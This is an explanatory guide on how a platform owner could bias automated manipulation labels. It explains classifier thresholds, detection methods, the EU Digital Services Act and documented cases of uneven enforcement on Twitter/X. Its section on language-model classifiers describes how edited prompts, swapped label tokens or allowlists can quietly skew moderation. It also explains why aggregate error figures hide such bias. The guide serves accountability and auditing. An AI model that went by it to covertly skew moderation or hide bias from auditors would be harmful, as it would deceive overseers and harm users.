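# How to hold a platform's manipulation-detection AI to account when one owner controls it

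## What manipulation labels are and why a single owner matters

Social media companies use software to find accounts that misrepresent who runs them, such as profiles of invented people, hundreds of profiles run by one operator, or government staff posing as another country's citizens. A manipulation label is a decision that an account is deceptive in this way. Users sometimes see the label as a line of text near the account's name, but more often the company shows the account to fewer people or removes it. Companies make these decisions in enormous numbers, mostly by machine, and give few reasons for them.

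Networks suspected of manipulation are often arguing about an election or a war, so removing them or leaving them up helps one side. On several large platforms, one person can overrule everyone else in the company on that decision, and may have a stake in the argument. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a platform labels accounts evenly.

### The terms

An *influence operation* is an organised attempt to sway public opinion that hides who is behind it. Renée DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, describes one that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, exposed in June 2026. Operators linked to a private Chinese technology firm with provincial-level government clients had been using fake American personas to join the opposition to AI data centres. DiResta spent years studying such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group that has since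 closed, and has an interest in defending that kind of work. This interest matters more when DiResta assigns blame than when DiResta describes how the operation worked.

Plenty of real Americans object to data centres too, over electricity prices and water. DiResta points out that influence operations usually exploit existing disputes. Nobody can tell a fake objector from a real one by reading the objection, so platforms write their rules about conduct. The usual ground for removal is *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, a term Facebook brought into general use in 2018 for groups of accounts that act together while misleading others about who they are. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, for instance, an Iranian network worked on both Twitter and Reddit, where some of its accounts endorsed left-wing candidates for lesser offices.

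*Spam* uses much the same methods to make money. For example, a few hundred fake profiles might reply to every celebrity with the same cryptocurrency giveaway. X handles spam and political manipulation under one rule. Its risk assessment under EU law counts financially motivated spam, inauthentic engagement and the coordinated boosting of hashtags as violations of that rule (X, 2025). Readers therefore can't tell from a total for the rule how much of the activity was political.

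A *classifier* is a model that scores accounts or posts for how likely they are to break a rule. In 2021, Facebook engineers published the design of one called Deep Entity Classification. It scores an account partly by the accounts and groups it is connected to, because someone running a fake account can change its profile photo far more easily than its connections.

The model outputs only a score, so somebody has to pick the *threshold*, the score above which the platform acts. In 2018, the Pew Research Center counted bots on Twitter using Botometer, a public classifier that scored accounts from 0 to 1. Pew's count depended on the threshold it chose, which was 0.43.

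A *false positive* is a genuine account wrongly labelled as manipulation. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer in 2020 on accounts that they already knew to be human or automated, and a good many of the humans came out as bots. The threshold largely determines how many such errors a platform makes, and the arithmetic is less forgiving than it looks. Take an invented platform with 100 million accounts, 5 million of them fake. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the classifier catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine accounts. That makes 4 million correct labels and 475,000 wrong ones, so about one label in nine is a mistake. Now lower the threshold to 0.8, and suppose that the classifier catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine accounts. Correct labels rise to 4.5 million and wrong ones to 1.9 million, which is three labels in ten.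 Nobody has rewritten a rule, and 1.4 million more real people have a label on their accounts. (X concedes in its risk assessment that false positives are an inherent risk of moderation, and mentions moderator bias, language skills, staffing and the limits of automated tools as possible causes.)

*Attribution* is a claim about who runs a network, such as a government or a contractor. A *takedown* is the removal of a network, often with a public announcement. On 26 October 2022, for example, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that it had removed before the midterms, and attributed three to China and three to Iran. The size of a takedown is a poor guide to its importance, since 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets in that release had no likes.

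### What a platform can do with a label

A platform can show the label to users, as Twitter did from August 2020 with its tags for state-affiliated media. It can reduce the account's reach. X, for example, keeps posts that carry certain labels out of its recommendations, so people who don't follow the account mostly won't see them, though followers still may. It can suspend the account. It can also announce what it found, as X did in August 2026 with a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts.

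Outsiders can notice some of these actions much more easily than others. Anyone can dispute a public tag, and followers can see that a suspended account has gone. A quiet cut in reach may show only as a falling view count, which has many other possible explanations. If a platform ignores a high score, outsiders see no change, though the decision greatly benefits whoever runs the account. X says that an account stays eligible for amplification and recommendation until X's systems flag it.

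### Why outsiders must take part of it on trust

The company usually holds the best evidence for a label. DiResta lists IP addresses (the numeric addresses from which devices connect), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. Fifty profiles might have different names and writing styles but log in one after another from the same phone. The company can quickly see this pattern, which a researcher cannot detect by reading the posts.

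DiResta writes that even Twitter might have good technical grounds for placing a network in China without knowing who ran it, whether the Chinese government directed it or what it was for. Outside researchers can sometimes help answer those questions because they can follow a network across several platforms, which no single company can do. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford group published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. Some of the extra evidence it gathered supported the platform's description of a network, and some did not.

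But the researchers who analysed takedowns worked from data that the companies chose to hand over. That data would not include a network that a company detected and left alone, or genuine accounts that it removed one at a time and never announced. Anyone who relies on a label therefore takes part of it on trust, most of all on the question at issue here, which is why one network got a label and a similar one did not.

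### What changes when one person has the final say

A company is easier to trust when several people have to agree on what it does. In an ordinary listed company, a head of safety can object to an order, a chief executive who insists on it answers to a board, and shareholders can replace the board. This helps even if none of them cares about fairness, because they want different things and an odd instruction has to get past several of them, any of whom might write it down, leak it or refuse. Twitter was such a company, with a single class of shares, one vote per share and no majority shareholder, until Elon Musk bought it on 27 October 2022.

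A *controlling owner* is a person whose shares or votes let them decide how the platform is run without anyone else's agreement. Employees can argue or resign, but if they refuse an order, no board, shareholder vote or rival executive can overrule the owner. The owner may not even have to give an order, because staff who know the owner's politics can guess which removals will get them in trouble.

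None of this is evidence that any owner has manipulated a label. Concentrated control can also protect users, since an owner who doesn't answer to a board can refuse a government's request to remove its critics from the platform. In May 2025 Pavel Durov, who runs the messaging service Telegram, said he had refused a request from the head of French foreign intelligence to act against conservative Romanian channels before Romania's presidential election. The French authorities denied it. Outsiders have no good way to check either account, and the same would be true if Durov had agreed to such a request.

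A person can control a platform without being its sole owner, and may hold well under half the shares if those shares carry extra votes. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put Musk's stake in SpaceX, now X's parent company, at roughly 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes in April 2026, before the company sold shares to the public. The gap arises because Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to regulators, lists 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares on 15 October 2026, so Class B made up 39% of the shares and about 87% of the votes.

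The two arrangements are much the same for day-to-day decisions about labels, but not for anyone gathering evidence. A listed company has outside shareholders and must publish its accounts, its risks and its dealings with its directors, whereas the sole owner of a private company can keep nearly all of that information private.

### Who controls the main platforms now

X's corporate parent has changed twice since March 2025. X Holdings, the company that held the platform, went to Musk's AI company xAI on 28 March 2025, and xAI went to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, on 2 February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market that June. The person in charge stayed the same throughout. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the listing, the company accounts for both deals as transactions between entities under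 common control. (Who counts as X's provider in EU law is a separate question.)

The SpaceX prospectus shows how little anyone other than Musk can do. Musk was to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing. Class B holders elect 51% of the board, and only they can remove him as director, chief executive or chairman. Because one person holds more than half the votes, Nasdaq's rules exempt SpaceX from several requirements, including a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX told investors it would use some of these exemptions. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf needs 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offer price. Most shareholder proposals require the same stake, held for six months. A pension fund that suspected X of protecting a friendly network could therefore do little through a lawsuit or a shareholder proposal.

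The platform's parent company may change again. In October, Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the two companies' boards had formed special committees to explore a merger. Mullick (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* that Musk might hold 56% of the votes in the combined company, which is less than he has today but still a majority.

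Musk also runs Tesla and once served as Senior Advisor to the President, and his company SpaceX both sells to the US government and needs its licences. According to Novaknown's *Musk Lost a $458m Bet on the Congress* (2026), which draws on Forbes and other outlets, Musk spent at least $458 million trying to keep Congress Republican in the November 2026 midterms, and the Republicans lost both chambers. The article also reports that SpaceX has more than $8 billion in missile-defence contracts, and that at least eight enforcement cases against Musk's companies were dropped while Republicans were in control. The count of cases comes from the advocacy group Public Citizen and doesn't show why the agencies dropped them. Still, an owner in this position plainly has something to gain or lose from which political accounts X treats as fake.

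Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, the parent of Facebook and Instagram, while owning well under a fifth of its equity, because he holds shares that carry ten votes each. Meta gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund in December 2024. The following month it agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts, so a moderation decision had already led to a financial dispute with a president.

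Telegram is the closest of the five to sole ownership. Durov says he owns all of it, and the company has raised money by selling bonds, which carry no votes. Durov also has a personal reason to care what governments think of the service, because French judges placed him under formal investigation in August 2024 over crimes users had committed on it.

Truth Social belongs to Trump Media, which President Trump founded. Trump moved his shares into a trust in December 2024, with his son Donald Trump Jr. as trustee, so the political interest is very direct even though the president does not vote the shares himself. The News International reported in June that the platform would stay inside the company (*Trump Media drops Truth Social spin-off plan amid TAE fusion merger*, 2026). But control may soon loosen. Trump Media (2026) has called a shareholder vote for 14 December on a merger with TAE Technologies,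 a fusion energy firm. Trump Media's present shareholders would own about half of the combined company, so the trust's percentage would roughly halve.

TikTok's US business is an exception because no single investor has a majority. Control passed in January 2026 to a group that includes the software company Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, kept 19.9%. Techdirt, an opinionated technology blog, calls the buyers Trump's friends. Whether or not that is accurate, they have gained from official goodwill. The Justice Department decided in July that the app no longer posed a national security threat, and in August the White House lifted the ban on it from government devices. The worry here is more that several investors all want to stay on good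 terms with the same administration than that one person will act on a whim.

### The Digital Services Act in outline

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates these decisions more extensively than any other law. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates and supervises these platforms. At least once a year, each must assess the systemic risks of its service, including risks to elections and civic debate, and pay for an independent audit. They must also give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Meta, X and TikTok all run designated platforms. Smaller services such as Truth Social have fewer duties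 and answer to national authorities. X published its third yearly assessment in August 2025. The DSA required X to consider its recommender and moderation systems, its terms and how it enforces them, its advertising and its use of data, but does not list ownership as a factor.

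## Finding the points where an owner can change the result

In a hypothetical case, forty accounts post a link to the same article within ten minutes. The article accuses a factory of polluting a river, and the person who controls the platform owns the factory. The accounts might belong to residents who agreed on a time in a group chat, or to one contractor with forty phones. The case passes through about ten steps, from the wording of the rule to the handling of an appeal, and the owner could change the result at any of them. Some changes would leave a public trace, while others would leave only one line in a file that a few engineers can open.

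### From the written rule to the score

The written rule is the most visible step. If the owner rewords it so that posting a link at an agreed time counts as manipulation, anyone can compare the new page with an archived copy. But moderators don't work from the public page alone. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy of documents that runs from platform-wide rules down to detailed guidelines for the people who label examples. A sentence added to those guidelines could also get the residents flagged for manipulation. Only policy staff, moderators and contractors would see it, and the only evidence of the change would be the earlier version, if the company kept it.

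The next point where an owner can change the result is the training examples. Reviewers mark accounts or posts as breaking the rule or not, and engineers train a classifier to reproduce their marks. X says in its *DSA Transparency Report* that it trains or validates its models on thousands of labels, some from moderators' own cases and some from random samples. An owner could have reviewers mark earlier residents' campaigns as fake. The classifier would then give similar accounts high scores, though its code would not mention factories. This way of cheating is slow and hard to hide, because many reviewers have to go along with it and every label stays in the dataset. An auditor who obtained the dataset could have other people relabel a sample and compare the two sets of labels, but outsiders normally can't obtain it.

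Engineers also choose which kinds of similarity count as signs of coordination. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), a study of Twitter, uses five: reposting the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, reposting the same source very quickly, and writing similar text. Other researchers connect accounts that do the same thing within a fixed period, as *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes. The forty accounts would stand out on links and on timing. If an engineer shortened the time window from ten minutes to ten seconds, most of them would no longer stand out on timing. The code's history would record who made the change and when, and other engineers could find it if they had a reason to look.

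### One detection method in detail

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents an academic method rather than any platform's own, but it shows how many choices such a system contains.

It starts by listing what each account has reposted, and which hashtags and links it has used in its own posts. For each of these three signals, it drops accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts, then items that fewer than ten accounts used, then accounts left with fewer than ten different items. This filter removed all but 227 of the 2,519 accounts in one Iranian operation in the test data. It would also drop forty new accounts that had posted only one link, no matter who ran them.

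For the remaining accounts, the method counts how often each one used each item and gives rarer items more weight. The weight is ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 10 shared gets a weight of 4.6, and a hashtag that 500 used gets 1.1. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weighted counts, which is 0 if they have no items in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions. The method then connects every pair with a similarity above 0 to form a network of accounts.

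Raw similarity is misleading because two people who post all day will overlap a lot by chance. The method therefore compares each pair with 100,000 random draws at the same two levels of activity, in which popular items come up more often than rare ones. If β of those draws are at least as similar as the real pair, the pair's p-value is (1 + β)/(1 + 100,000), and a tiny value means chance is a poor explanation. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74, but the less active pair had a p-value under 0.01 and the busier pair had one above 0.9. The busier two were less alike than chance would usually make them.

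The last steps use the pairs to rank accounts. In the best-performing of eight variants, the method multiplies each pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiplies those products across all the accounts that each account overlaps with. The accounts with the lowest scores rank highest.

Silva and colleagues tried this on nine Twitter datasets, with about 10,000 accounts that the platform had attributed to influence operations and about 142,000 control accounts that had posted on related topics. They measured the chance that a random account from the operation ranks as more suspicious than a random control account, so guessing would score 0.5. The best variant averaged about 0.75. It scored close to 1 on a Venezuelan operation but 0.34 on one of the Iranian ones, where it usually ranked the control accounts as more suspicious.

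The test has a serious weakness here because its labels came from the platform. Accounts from any network the platform had spared could only have entered the data as controls, so a method would have scored better for not flagging them.

Silva and colleagues also point out that their method ignores timing and can mistake shared interests for coordination. The problem is general. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025, first published in 2022) reports good results for finding coordination but limited results for telling whether that coordination is authentic. Residents with a group chat, for example, really are coordinated. Somebody has to decide whether they are also deceptive, and the company holds the best evidence for that.

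### From the score to the appeal

Even researchers with no stake in the answer have to judge how strict to be. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) pruned its network of similar accounts especially strictly to avoid accusing ordinary users. A platform makes the same judgement when it sets its threshold, and it doesn't have to use the same one for everybody. An owner could have engineers lower it for posts about one topic or one country. A big change would be hard to hide from staff, since X says its engineers re-examine an automated system when its volume jumps or drops, or when the rate of complaints or successful appeals shifts markedly. But a change that caught a few hundred residents wouldn't trigger that review.

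Changes to the allowlist, the list of exempt accounts, are even harder to notice. If the forty accounts praised the factory and belonged to a contractor, someone could add them to the list, and their later scores would have no effect. The list itself is the evidence, so an investigator needs its past versions as well as the current one.

Classifiers don't find every network. X also has people who investigate large or technically sophisticated evasion, partly with information from outside the platform, but they can't look into everything. X says in its risk assessment that information from EU, French, German and Romanian ministries, among others, informed its safety team's work around elections. An owner who wanted to protect a network could have such a tip ignored. Inside the company, the trace would be a missing case, but the ministry would know it had sent the tip and could see that the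 accounts were still there.

When investigators find a network, someone decides whether to name its operators. An owner with business in the country involved might prefer vaguer wording or a finding that the evidence was inconclusive. Earlier drafts and the investigators' notes would show the change, and another platform that had followed the same operators might also reveal it. A company can also remove a network without announcing it, so lists such as the one in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian networks and a domestic Pakistani one, may be incomplete.

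The sanction can differ too. Since October, X has required flagged accounts to complete a test designed to show that the user is a real person (MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026)). That test would be a nuisance for the residents, but a suspension would end their campaign. If the platform suspended the owner's critics and only tested the owner's supporters for the same conduct, each user would be notified about their own case, but nobody outside the platform would have both sets of notices to compare.

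Appeals are the last chance to correct a mistake. X's figures for April to September, evidently of 2024, show about 237,000 complaints from EU users about suspended accounts, of which X upheld about 59,000, or one in four. In Germany the median reply took 0.1 hours, or six minutes. That is little time for a person to judge whether forty neighbours are real, though many of these appeals presumably concerned plain spam. An owner could have the system automatically reject appeals from one group. Those users would get fast refusals, much like the ones ordinary spammers get.

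### When the classifier is a language model

A trained classifier is hard to adapt quickly to a new policy. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling the old examples is often impractical when a platform revises its guidelines. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can judge posts without labelled examples. Staff put the policy and the posts into the model's instructions, called the *prompt*, and the model answers "flag" or "don't flag". They can change the policy by editing the prompt.

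Suppose the prompt tells the model to flag groups that mislead others about who they are. The owner has someone add a sentence: "Treat organised campaigns against manufacturers as probably paid." From the next account onwards this applies to everyone on the platform, and no reviewer has had to mark anybody as fake. (Edits to the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, changed its answers across X in 2025.)

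Small edits can also change decisions by accident. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested this on 2,115 user requests to create playlists, which moderators had already labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several styles. It was right 78.9% of the time with a version that had altered punctuation and 79.0% with a more concise version, a difference well within chance. Yet the two versions led to different decisions on some of the same requests, a change that someone checking only accuracy would have missed.

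*Safety-Flag* (2026) found larger swings when it exchanged the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt and left the policy unchanged. On a benchmark called Ethics, the swap cut the share of acceptable items that Google's Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged from 26% to 4%, but raised the share of bad items it missed from 6% to 46%. In another test, rewording the policy cut the false alarm rate of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 49%. These are small models, and stronger ones may well cope better with a swapped letter. That would do little to protect against an owner, because a stronger model would probably also follow a slanted instruction more faithfully.

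An owner could also leave the prompt alone and change the model. No written policy covers every case, so the model has to resolve ambiguity in each decision, as *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) points out in a study of reclaimed slurs. Two models given the same sentence about deception could therefore treat the residents differently. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes keeping the models fixed and changing policy by updating a store of labelled precedents. This would make changes more orderly, but whoever edits the precedents would control the outcome.

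Language models make auditing easier in one respect, because their prompts are plain text. An auditor who has yesterday's prompt and today's can run both on the same accounts and count the decisions that differ, but only if the company saved the old one. Palla and colleagues observe that documenting every small change is a burden, and that skipping it makes shifts in enforcement hard to follow.

### How far machines already decide

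On X, machines make nearly all the decisions about manipulation. In the same six months, X reported about 79.9 million automated suspensions of EU accounts for platform manipulation and spam, against about 18,800 after a user report and a manual review, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told British MPs it had suspended 800 million accounts worldwide under this rule in 2024. Most of these were presumably crude spam that no person needed to see, and the ratio doesn't show who decides about a political network that a team has investigated for weeks.

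X describes its tools as a mix of machine-learning models and heuristics, which are hand-written rules about typical patterns of behaviour or wording. Some of what the models flag goes to a reviewer, and some triggers automatic action if the model has been accurate in the past. But AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, found that X reported purely manual moderation in the EU's database of moderation decisions, which contradicts X's own transparency reports.

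Meta is moving the same way and has said more about which decisions it will leave to people. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules, once those systems consistently did better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta says that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It says people will keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's test results cover only scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, not how well the systems tell a residents' campaign from one run by a hired contractor. That is harder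 to check because nobody can be sure of the right answer.

### Why the average barely moves

The European Commission explains that the DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Even a severe bias against a small group can leave those figures almost unchanged.

Suppose that a platform has 300 million accounts and 1% of them (3 million) are fake. Its classifier catches 90% of the fakes (2.7 million) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 297 million genuine accounts (1.485 million), so it flags 4.185 million accounts in total. Its *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, is 64.5%.

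Suppose that 100,000 of the genuine accounts belong to people who criticise the owner, and that the error rate rises from 0.5% to 2% for them alone. The platform now wrongly flags 2,000 critics instead of 500. Total flags rise by 1,500 to 4,186,500, and precision falls from 64.52% to 64.49%. Rounded to one decimal place, the published figure doesn't change. Even if the platform flagged all 100,000 critics, precision would still be 63.0%, and the platform could attribute the drop to a busy quarter.

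Favouritism is just as hard to spot. If the platform put a friendly network of 3,000 fakes on its allowlist, it would catch 2,700 fewer fakes, and precision would again fall by about 0.02 points.

Even an honest check of a random sample of flagged accounts doesn't solve the problem. Before launching an automated system, X has people review a test sample to confirm its precision. In the invented case, a sample of 10,000 flagged accounts would contain about five wrongly flagged critics, instead of one without the bias. The reviewers would mark all five as mistakes, among more than 3,500 others, and have no reason to look at them again. To find the bias, someone would have to sample critics directly. Among 2,000 randomly chosen critics, about 40 would have wrong labels instead of 10.

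Meta's reporting shows how an average can hide a brief rise in errors. Meta began publishing a global figure for "enforcement precision" in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). For the last quarter of 2025, it said that its rate of mistakes had stayed consistent, except that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period. Readers know about the bug because Meta chose to mention it. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced. Because it divides by everything posted rather than by everything removed, even 100 million wrong removals in a quarter with 100 billion posts would be only 0.1%.

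### An innocent failure

A platform can wrongly label many people without anyone intending it. In early March 2026, users complained on X and Reddit that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors". Some said they mostly liked, reposted or bookmarked things and rarely posted. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, then said that a bug in a new spam filter had falsely flagged a subset of accounts for roughly 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of those affected (PiunikaWeb (2026)).

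Much of the evidence suggests this was an ordinary mistake. X had announced a drive against automated accounts in February, the victims had no obvious politics in common, and the company admitted the fault and reversed nearly all of it within days. But Bier's explanation doesn't cover every complaint. One user said X had kept their account with 249,000 followers suspended for more than four months, which a 12-hour bug can't explain, and others said X refused their appeals within seconds.

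An innocent fault can also affect some groups more than others. A filter that flags accounts for reposting a lot and writing little will hit whichever communities behave that way, so a cluster of mistakes in one group is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent. On 3 September another wave of suspensions began, this time for "deceptive behaviour". Funaki (2026), in *Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生、時間経過で解除の報告も（2026年9月）*, a report on a Japanese app-news site, had the impression that people who trade fan merchandise were especially affected. X had made no announcement. Funaki suggested that an update to its AI spam detection might be the cause, but nobody outside the company could check.

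## What documented cases of uneven enforcement show

People who lose an account often believe the platform singled them out, so accusations of uneven enforcement are common, and most prove little. The well-known cases have better evidence, though its quality varies. In a *documented* case, an internal record or a public admission shows who made a decision. In a *measured* case, outsiders have used a repeatable method to show that a platform treated some accounts or links differently from others, though they may not know who ordered it. In an *inferred* case, the only evidence is the outcome and a motive, as when a critic of the owner loses an account. One episode can fall into different categories for different claims, since proof that a company blocked something is not proof that its owner asked for the block.

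Few of the famous cases concern manipulation labels. Most concern privacy rules, ranking or links. They are therefore evidence of how an owner behaves when he can intervene, but only indirect evidence of how the platform treats suspected fake accounts.

### Suspensions of Musk's critics

The clearest written order concerns Chad Loder, a left-leaning activist who had helped identify participants in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Twitter suspended Loder in November 2022, within weeks of Musk's purchase. Bowden (2023), in *Free speech 'absolutist' Elon Musk personally ordered the Twitter suspension*, relays Bloomberg's report of an internal message that read "Suspension: direct request from Elon Musk". The company told Loder only that the suspension was for ban evasion, which means using a new account to get round an earlier suspension. Loder says the company made that up. The message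 doesn't give Musk's reason, and he may have believed that Loder was evading a ban. Even so, an auditor who read only Twitter's notices to users would have counted this as a routine case.

The best-known suspensions came a month later, beginning with @elonjet, an account run by Jack Sweeney that used public flight data to post the movements of Musk's private jet. On 6 November Musk had promised to leave it up, even though he considered it a risk to his safety. Twitter suspended it on 14 December and changed its rules to prohibit sharing another person's current location without consent. Sweeney ran similar accounts for jets used by Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and several Russian oligarchs, and Fortune (2022) reported that these stayed live for hours afterwards. Because the same person ran all the accounts using the same method, this is an unusually close comparison for a news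 report. But Twitter suspended the other trackers later that day, and staff may have needed the time to find them.

On the Thursday, Twitter suspended reporters from The New York Times, The Washington Post, CNN, Voice of America and other outlets, several of whom had been writing about the new rule. Musk accused them of *doxxing* (publishing someone's private details) and said the same rules applied to journalists as to everyone else. Ella Irwin, then head of trust and safety, told The Verge that Twitter would suspend any account that broke its privacy rules and put other users at risk. *Elon Musk reinstates suspended journalists as rift deepens* (Anderson and O'Brien, 2022) describes cases that fit this explanation badly. Matt Binder of Mashable said he had shared no location data, only a screenshot of a police statement about a stalking incident Musk had alleged. Linette Lopez, who had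 written critically about Tesla, had posted court documents containing an old email address of Musk's.

Musk then polled Twitter's users, and after 58.7% of respondents voted to restore the accounts at once, the company restored most of them. Public evidence therefore shows that he could end the suspensions, but his part in starting them is an inference, because Bloomberg reported that Irwin had directed them.

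Twitter also stopped users from linking to accounts on Mastodon, a rival network, and flagged some of those links as potential malware. Of the December decisions, this one is most like a manipulation label, because a malware warning implies deception. The cybersecurity journalist Brian Krebs called the warning a lie. Twitter banned Mastodon's own account after it posted about the jet tracker, but the reason for the ban was unclear.

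### Musk's own posts and links to rivals

On Sunday 12 February 2023, President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's got about 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, describes the response. Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night, and his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it, and by Monday afternoon they had deployed code that raised the ranking of Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 and let his account bypass the rules that stop one person from flooding the feed. Some engineers suspected a genuine fault, because by internal estimates his posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have.

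Musk called Platformer's article "bogus", blamed an employee who was leaving for Google, and said Twitter would sue that person. He also said that his likes and views over six months disproved the story, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as main posts (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). Platformer's reporters stood by their account.

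*Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) reports that Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, collected Musk's figures through Twitter's API, the interface that lets programs read its data. Musk's impressions rose 737% in the hours of the reported change. This fits Platformer's story, but Graham tracked only one account, with no comparison group, and a public row about someone's posts can also drive up views. Although the episode was about ranking, Musk's exemption from the anti-flooding rules worked much like an allowlist containing only his account.

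Outsiders could compare how X handled links to different sites. On 15 August 2023 The Washington Post reported that links on X to The New York Times, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack took about five seconds to open. Reuters found a similar delay in its own tests. *Musk's X throttles links to news sites and social media rivals* (BusinessLIVE, 2023) reports that the delay seemed to have gone by late afternoon, and that X confirmed removing it but gave no reason.

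A month later, The Markup's *Twitter is still throttling competitors' links* (2023) showed that X had only partly stopped slowing links. Its reporters listed 20 sites they suspected X of slowing and drew a control group at random from 1,924 other domains. They then requested the links every hour for four days from New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took 2,544 milliseconds on average to redirect, compared with 39 milliseconds for the control group. The same four sites opened quickly through Bitly, another link-shortening service, so the delay did not come from the sites. X didn't respond to The Markup.

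This is the best measurement in the record, and it leaves little doubt that X treated rivals' links differently, but it doesn't show who gave the order. A company with thousands of shareholders might also want to slow links to its competitors, although that motive explains less well the delay on links to Reuters and The New York Times, both of which Musk had publicly criticised.

### Two blocked stories, four years apart

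In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Twitter locked the New York Post's account and stopped users from sharing its story about a laptop that reportedly belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter cited its rule against hacked material, at a time when platforms feared a repeat of Russia's 2016 hack of Democratic officials. It soon stopped relying on that rule but kept the block under another, on private information, because the story showed people's email addresses. It lifted the block and unlocked the account before the election, and Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, later apologised. Facebook also limited the story's reach, which Mark Zuckerberg later said was wrong.

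In September 2024 the independent reporter Ken Klippenstein linked on X to a newsletter containing a 271-page dossier on JD Vance, then the Republican vice-presidential candidate. Trump's campaign had apparently compiled it while vetting him. X suspended Klippenstein within hours, saying the document contained Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number (Stars and Stripes, 2024, reprinted from The Washington Post). Klippenstein answered that he had only linked to it. Musk, who had called the 2020 block "free speech suppression", said this was one of the most evil acts of doxxing he knew of.

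Musk had endorsed Trump two months earlier, so favouritism is an obvious suspicion. That suspicion gained support when The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the events, reported that Trump's campaign had worked with X to take down links to the dossier (Quartz relays the report). But Meta also blocked the dossier, citing its policy against hacked sources and foreign influence operations. The day after the suspension, US prosecutors charged three men with hacking the campaign for the Iranian government. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, thought X's decision looked hypocritical but followed the spirit of the privacy rule.

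A company can evidently change its stated reason for a block quite easily. Twitter switched the rule it cited within days in 2020, and in 2024 X and Meta reached the same result under different rules. Checking a decision against the cited rule will therefore catch very little. A more useful check is whether the company had applied that rule to comparable documents before.

### The Twitter Files

After the purchase, Musk gave internal documents to a few chosen writers, who published them in threads called The Twitter Files. Matt Taibbi, who wrote the thread on Twitter's block of the laptop story, reported seeing no evidence of government involvement. In a thread more relevant to labels, Bari Weiss reported that Twitter staff had built blacklists, kept certain posts from trending and reduced the visibility of whole accounts without telling the users. Twitter had done this since 2018 to accounts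 that broke its rules but not badly enough to be suspended, according to *What's actually in the Twitter Files* (2023), a brief from the University of Chicago podcast Capitalisn't.

One of Weiss's examples was Libs of TikTok, a conservative account run by Chaya Raichik. By Raichik's count, Twitter suspended it six times in 2022, each time for hateful conduct. In an October 2022 memo, the responsible committee conceded that the account had not directly broken the hateful conduct policy, but justified the suspensions by saying that the posts encouraged harassment of hospitals and doctors.

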